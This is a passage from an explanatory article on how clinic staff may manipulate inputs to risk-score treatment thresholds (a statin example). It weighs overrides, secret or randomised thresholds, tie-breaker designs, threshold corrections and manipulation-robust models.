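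*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* describes a trial in which software calculated a patient's 30-day risk of a suicide attempt during check-in, using only existing data on diagnoses, medications, past visits and demographics.

Kaur and colleagues find that excluding inputs from a model only because people can manipulate them is generally a mistake. Smoking is one such input, because no device reports whether a patient smokes. Men like the man of 60 score 9.2% as non-smokers and 14.5% as smokers, and a model without smoking would give them all the average. If one in ten smokes, the average is 9.7%, and the smokers lose a statin they clearly qualify for. If one in five smokes, it is 10.3%, and all the non-smokers qualify too. Dropping an input makes more sense when it can be replaced with one that is harder to manipulate, such as a laboratory test for nicotine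 by-products.

The clinic must also decide which score counts. Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues tie the calculation to a trigger event, such as an annual visit. Staff should not be able to choose the date, since a review just after a birthday raises the score. A single blood pressure reading is noisy. If the monitor takes three readings from everyone and records the average, the chance that the man of 60 reaches 143 mmHg by luck falls from 16% to about 4%. This takes a few more minutes per patient.

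A first score goes out of date, because some patients just below 10% will qualify at a later review and start a statin. A short follow-up limits this problem. In Odeh-Couvertier and colleagues' example, researchers measure outcomes six months after the visit, and the outcome can be a change in cholesterol instead of the heart attacks that the model predicts. Changes in cholesterol can be measured sooner, but they are only indirect evidence about heart attacks.

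The clinic should log every recalculation with its time, inputs, model version and threshold, and the name of the person who entered each value. The log should also show what staff saw. In the Stanford study of deterioration alerts, Gallo and colleagues could not reliably separate real alerts from silent test alerts. They also could not tell which patients had comfort-care-only orders at the time of scoring, although the intervention excluded those patients. They had to leave both groups in the analysis. Staff may resent such detailed records of their work, so the clinic should tell them what the log is for.

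The clinic can run the model for a few months before anyone sees the scores. This shows how many patients fall on each side of the 10% threshold when nobody has a reason to alter a score, but it makes some patients who would qualify wait for treatment.

### An open override

Doctors who disagree with a score need a way to act on their judgment without changing the inputs. The software can let them offer or withhold the statin regardless of the score and prompt them for a reason. Unlike altered inputs, overrides don't move patients across the threshold, so the patients on either side of it stay comparable. Similarly, *Effect of a stepped-care trauma rehabilitation programme for migrants in Germany*, a study protocol, allows staff to depart from the cutoff in single cases but not to manipulate the score systematically.

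Overrides make the estimate less precise. If they cut the jump in treatment from 100 percentage points to 50, the study needs about four times as many patients for the same precision. The clinic would still do better to accept this than to limit overrides, because doctors who ran out of them might go back to changing the blood pressures they record. It would also do well to read the reasons doctors give for overrides. If "family history" appears hundreds of times, the model's developers know to add it as an input.

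An override removes the motive for manipulation only if it gets the patient the treatment, so it does little when an insurer pays only above the threshold or when patients compete for a scarce organ.

### Telling people the threshold

Some evidence suggests that keeping a threshold rule secret reduces manipulation. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) cites a study of an eligibility rule in Colombia. After local officials learned the rule, manipulation amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget.

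Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) also ran an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, reported in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*. An app recorded how participants used their phones, and a formula used those records to guess characteristics such as income. Participants received more money if the formula guessed, for example, that they had a high income. Some knew only the goal, while others saw the formula and had a calculator for trying out different behaviour. Those who saw the formula moved in the rewarded direction on 75% of the behaviours measured, compared with 39% for those who did not. Publishing an ordinary formula increased its prediction error by 23%.

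Each challenge lasted only a week, which gave participants little time to work out a hidden formula, whereas clinic staff would have years. The paper also recounts the story of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a lender's decisions for several months, then took $30,000 in a day. Shao and colleagues found that secrecy can also backfire when people respond to outdated rules.

The main objection to secrecy is that people are owed the reason for a decision about them. European data protection law requires organisations to give the people concerned "meaningful information about the logic" of automated systems. Björkegren and colleagues note that obscuring a rule to prevent manipulation defeats a major goal of transparency, which is to let people know how others judge them. This objection is especially strong in medicine, because a patient deciding whether to take a pill every day for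 decades needs to know her risk, and a doctor cannot sensibly override a score without seeing it.

The clinic can meet most of this duty by controlling when people learn the score. Staff enter and lock the inputs, and the software then shows the score, the threshold and how much each input contributed. A nurse measuring blood pressure therefore doesn't see how many points the patient needs, although anyone can still open a public calculator on a phone. Staff also need a way to correct honest errors while keeping the original value in the log.

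Another possibility is to publish the rule but have the software draw each patient's threshold at random between 9% and 11% once the inputs are locked, so that nobody can aim at it. A patient at 9.5% then has a 25% chance of an offer, and a patient at 10.5% has a 75% chance. The researcher compares patients with the same score but different thresholds. Patients can have a full explanation, although some will dislike hearing that chance played a part.

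This also weakens clinicians' incentive to raise scores. Earlier, some staff thought treatment justified raising a score by up to 0.8 points. Raising it by a full point now adds only 50 percentage points to the chance of treatment, which by their standard justifies a rise of only 0.4 points, so they no longer have reason to do it. The same holds for any range wider than 0.8 points. This design does not stop a false "yes" for smoking, which takes the man of 60 from a 10% chance of treatment to certainty in one click.

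Changing the threshold over time helps in a similar way, because patients with the same score then get treatment in some months and not in others. Patients who arrive in different months may differ, so *Effectiveness of an Emergency Department–Based Machine Learning Clinical Decision Support Tool*, the protocol for a study of falls among older adults, groups patients by arrival date.

### Choosing at random near the threshold

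A random threshold is a form of tie-breaker design. The simplest form, according to *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021), replaces one threshold with two. The clinic could treat everyone at 11% or more and nobody below 9%, and toss a coin for those in between. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) traces the idea to Campbell, who in 1969 described using chance to break ties among people with identical scores. Campbell's version would suit a clinic whose software stores whole percentages, because it could toss the coin only for patients at exactly 10%.

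Randomisation protects the estimate even if staff have raised some scores. Patients whom staff moved into the 9%-to-11% band have an even chance of getting the statin, so they end up in both groups. The coin must be tossed only once, after the score is locked. Staff still have a reason to push patients over 9% or 11%, but each crossing raises the chance of treatment by only 50 percentage points. In the cost-benefit model, they would raise scores that are up to 0.4 points below each edge, compared with up to 0.8 points below the earlier 10% threshold.

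Randomisation also makes the estimate more precise. Owen and Varian (2018), in *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design*, assume that scores are evenly spread and that outcomes follow one straight line for treated people and another for untreated people. If chance decides treatment for the middle share $\Delta$ of people, a pure threshold study would need

$$1+3\Delta^2(2-\Delta^2)$$

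times as many people to match the precision. For a full randomised trial, with $\Delta=1$, the ratio is 4.

The drawback is that some people who would benefit more from treatment miss out on it while people who would benefit less get it. Suppose the clinic has 8,000 patients with scores spread evenly from 6% to 14%, and that the statin prevents one in five events over ten years.

| Scores at which a coin decides | Precision, as a multiple of the threshold rule's | Patients above 10% who go without | Patients below 10% who get a statin | Extra events over ten years |
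|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9% to 11% | 1.4 | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| 8% to 12% | 2.3 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 4 |
| 6% to 14% | 4 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 16 |

A narrow band does little harm because a patient at 9.5% gains almost as much from a statin as one at 10.5%. The harm grows with the square of the band's width. Owen and Varian suggest choosing the narrowest band that gives a required share of a full trial's precision, because future knowledge is hard to value. A band from about 8.3% to 11.7% would give half the precision of a full trial and lead to three extra events.

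Owen and Varian also find that varying the chance of treatment gradually with the score, as the random threshold does, gives no more precise an estimate than a coin toss for the same loss of benefit. But gradual variation leaves staff no cutoff to aim for, an advantage their analysis does not consider.

The net figures combine harm to some patients with benefit to others. With the narrowest band, the 500 patients who go without a statin would have about 10 or 11 more events than under the ordinary rule, while the other 500 would have 9 or 10 fewer. Clinicians know that statins work, and many would refuse to withhold one at random from a patient with a risk score of 10.8%. The German trauma protocol gives this kind of concern as a reason for preferring a threshold design to a randomised trial.

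The clinic could instead treat everyone at 10% or more and toss a coin only between 8% and 10%. Nobody would lose a statin, 1,000 more patients would get one, and about 18 fewer events would follow, but drug use and side effects would increase. Owen and Varian examine off-centre bands like this for treatments that a small share of people get. In their example, randomising people in the second-highest tenth of scores cut the variance of the most important estimate to about 60% of its value under a comparable threshold design.

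The suicide screening trial avoided the problem by comparing two forms of help. For everyone with a predicted risk of 2% or more, the record system chose at random between an alert that interrupted the clinician and one that did not.

### Raising the threshold to offset manipulation

If the clinic expects staff to add 0.8 points, it could announce a threshold of 10.8% so that the effective threshold is 10% after manipulation. Bong models when this works. In the model, everyone whose expected benefit from treatment is above zero should be treated, and people can inflate their apparent benefit by up to $\rho$ before further manipulation stops being worthwhile. If $\rho$ is the same for everyone, the clinic can treat exactly the right people by announcing a threshold of $\rho$ instead of zero.

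Setting the threshold at 10.8% would restore the intended treatment decisions but make the effect impossible to measure at the threshold. Every patient with a latent score between 10% and 10.8% would have a recorded score of 10.8%, so no recorded scores would lie just below the threshold.

The correction also fails when some people can raise their scores more than others. Bong gives an example with two groups, one that can add up to 0.90 to its scores and one that can add only 0.35. To keep out everyone whom treatment would harm, a common threshold has to be 0.90. Members of the second group then need a true benefit of at least 0.55 to be treated, so those who would gain less than that go untreated. A threshold of 0.625 divides the error equally, leaving the effective threshold 0.275 too low for the first group and 0.275 too high for the second.

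Bong also simulated three groups, with limits of 0.90, 0.70 and 0.35. The table shows the average results for several choices of threshold.

| Announced threshold | Share of people treated | Share of the possible benefit achieved | Average loss in the worst-affected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no correction | 87% | 55% | 0.168 |
| 0.63, smallest loss for the worst-affected group | 60% | 93% | 0.027 |
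| 0.77, largest total benefit | 52% | 96% | 0.044 |
| 0.90, no harmful treatment | 45% | 95% | 0.073 |
| A separate threshold for each group | 53% | Over 99% | 0.003 |

Separate thresholds work best, but Bong notes that laws or institutional rules may restrict them. The clinic would have to require higher scores from patients who own a blood pressure monitor or have a sympathetic doctor.

Raising the threshold, a common correction, looks even worse if most people do not manipulate. Suppose that one patient in five has a clinician willing to add up to 0.8 points, and that there are 1,000 patients in each percentage point. Raising the threshold from 10% to 10.8% stops 160 patients with latent scores from 9.2% to 10% from getting statins, but it also takes statins away from 640 patients with unmanipulated scores from 10% to 10.8%.

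### Models built to resist manipulation

Designers can build the expected manipulation into the model instead. In the Kenyan experiment, Björkegren and colleagues first paid participants to change single behaviours, such as the number of calls they received, to learn how hard each was to change. The number of texts sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people called during the working day. They then built a "strategy-robust" formula that relied less on behaviour that was easy to change, and so fit slightly worse when nobody manipulated anything.

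When participants could see the formulas, the robust one had an 11% smaller error on average than the ordinary one. Compared with a hidden formula, the robust one's error was 9.3% larger and the ordinary one's was 23% larger. The robust formula's advantage was clear only when the results for all the predicted characteristics were combined. For income alone, its error was 5% smaller, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

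In the clinic, a robust model might give less weight to blood pressure. If the weight were halved and the man of 60 still scored 9.2%, he would need a reading of about 150 mmHg to qualify, instead of 143. Fewer staff would think it worth raising a reading by 14 points than by 7, but the score would also rise less for patients whose blood pressure really is high.

The Kenyan results are encouraging, but a clinic differs in important ways. Participants' payments rose gradually with the formula's output, so the experiment gives no evidence about crowding at a threshold. People also varied widely in their ability to manipulate, and those at the 90th percentile found it twice as easy as those at the 10th. A hospital can hardly pay nurses to inflate readings to learn how hard they find it. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to predict how others would respond, but the predictions had a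 correlation of only 0.30 with the measured difficulty of manipulation.

### When a doctor thinks the model is wrong

Suppose a patient scores 9.5%, and her father and brother both had heart attacks in their forties. The model has no input for family history, and her doctor thinks her real risk is about 15%. The doctor types in a higher blood pressure so that she qualifies for treatment.

There is a serious case for doing this. If the doctor is right, a statin lowers the patient's risk by 3 percentage points, compared with 2 for a typical patient at the threshold. Bong proves that manipulation increases the total benefit of a treatment rule whenever the people it lets in gain more in total than they lose. Björkegren and colleagues add that manipulation can make decisions more accurate if the people a rule should reach find it easier to manipulate than others do. A doctor who changes scores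 only for patients she is worried about might meet that condition.

The first argument against the doctor's false reading is that it can harm other people. Owen and Varian recall the Lanarkshire milk experiment, which Student described in 1931. It aimed to measure how a daily ration of milk affected schoolchildren's health, but some schools gave the milk to the children they thought needed it most. Owen and Varian accept that this may have been the best use of the milk, but it badly damaged the attempt to measure the milk's effect. The doctor's false reading does similar damage and is harder to discover. In the earlier example, 200 such readings made a useful statin appear to have no effect, and a committee that believed the result might withdraw it from patients like hers.

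The false reading also stays in the patient's record, and another doctor may treat her for high blood pressure she does not have. Manipulation is also unfair, because it helps patients whose doctors are willing to do it, while others with the same family history get nothing. Where treatment is scarce, as with donor livers, someone else may lose a place.

If the clinic has an override, the doctor has little excuse for changing the blood pressure reading, because she can prescribe the statin and record the family history as her reason. The decision is harder when the system has no override, or when the insurer refuses to pay below 10%. The harm to her patient is then immediate, while the harm to the evidence is small and spread over many people, and some conscientious doctors will change the number. A written appeal to the insurer would be better if there is time for one. A health system that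 wants accurate inputs should make sure that its override works, and that the treatment it allows is paid for, before it switches the rule on.
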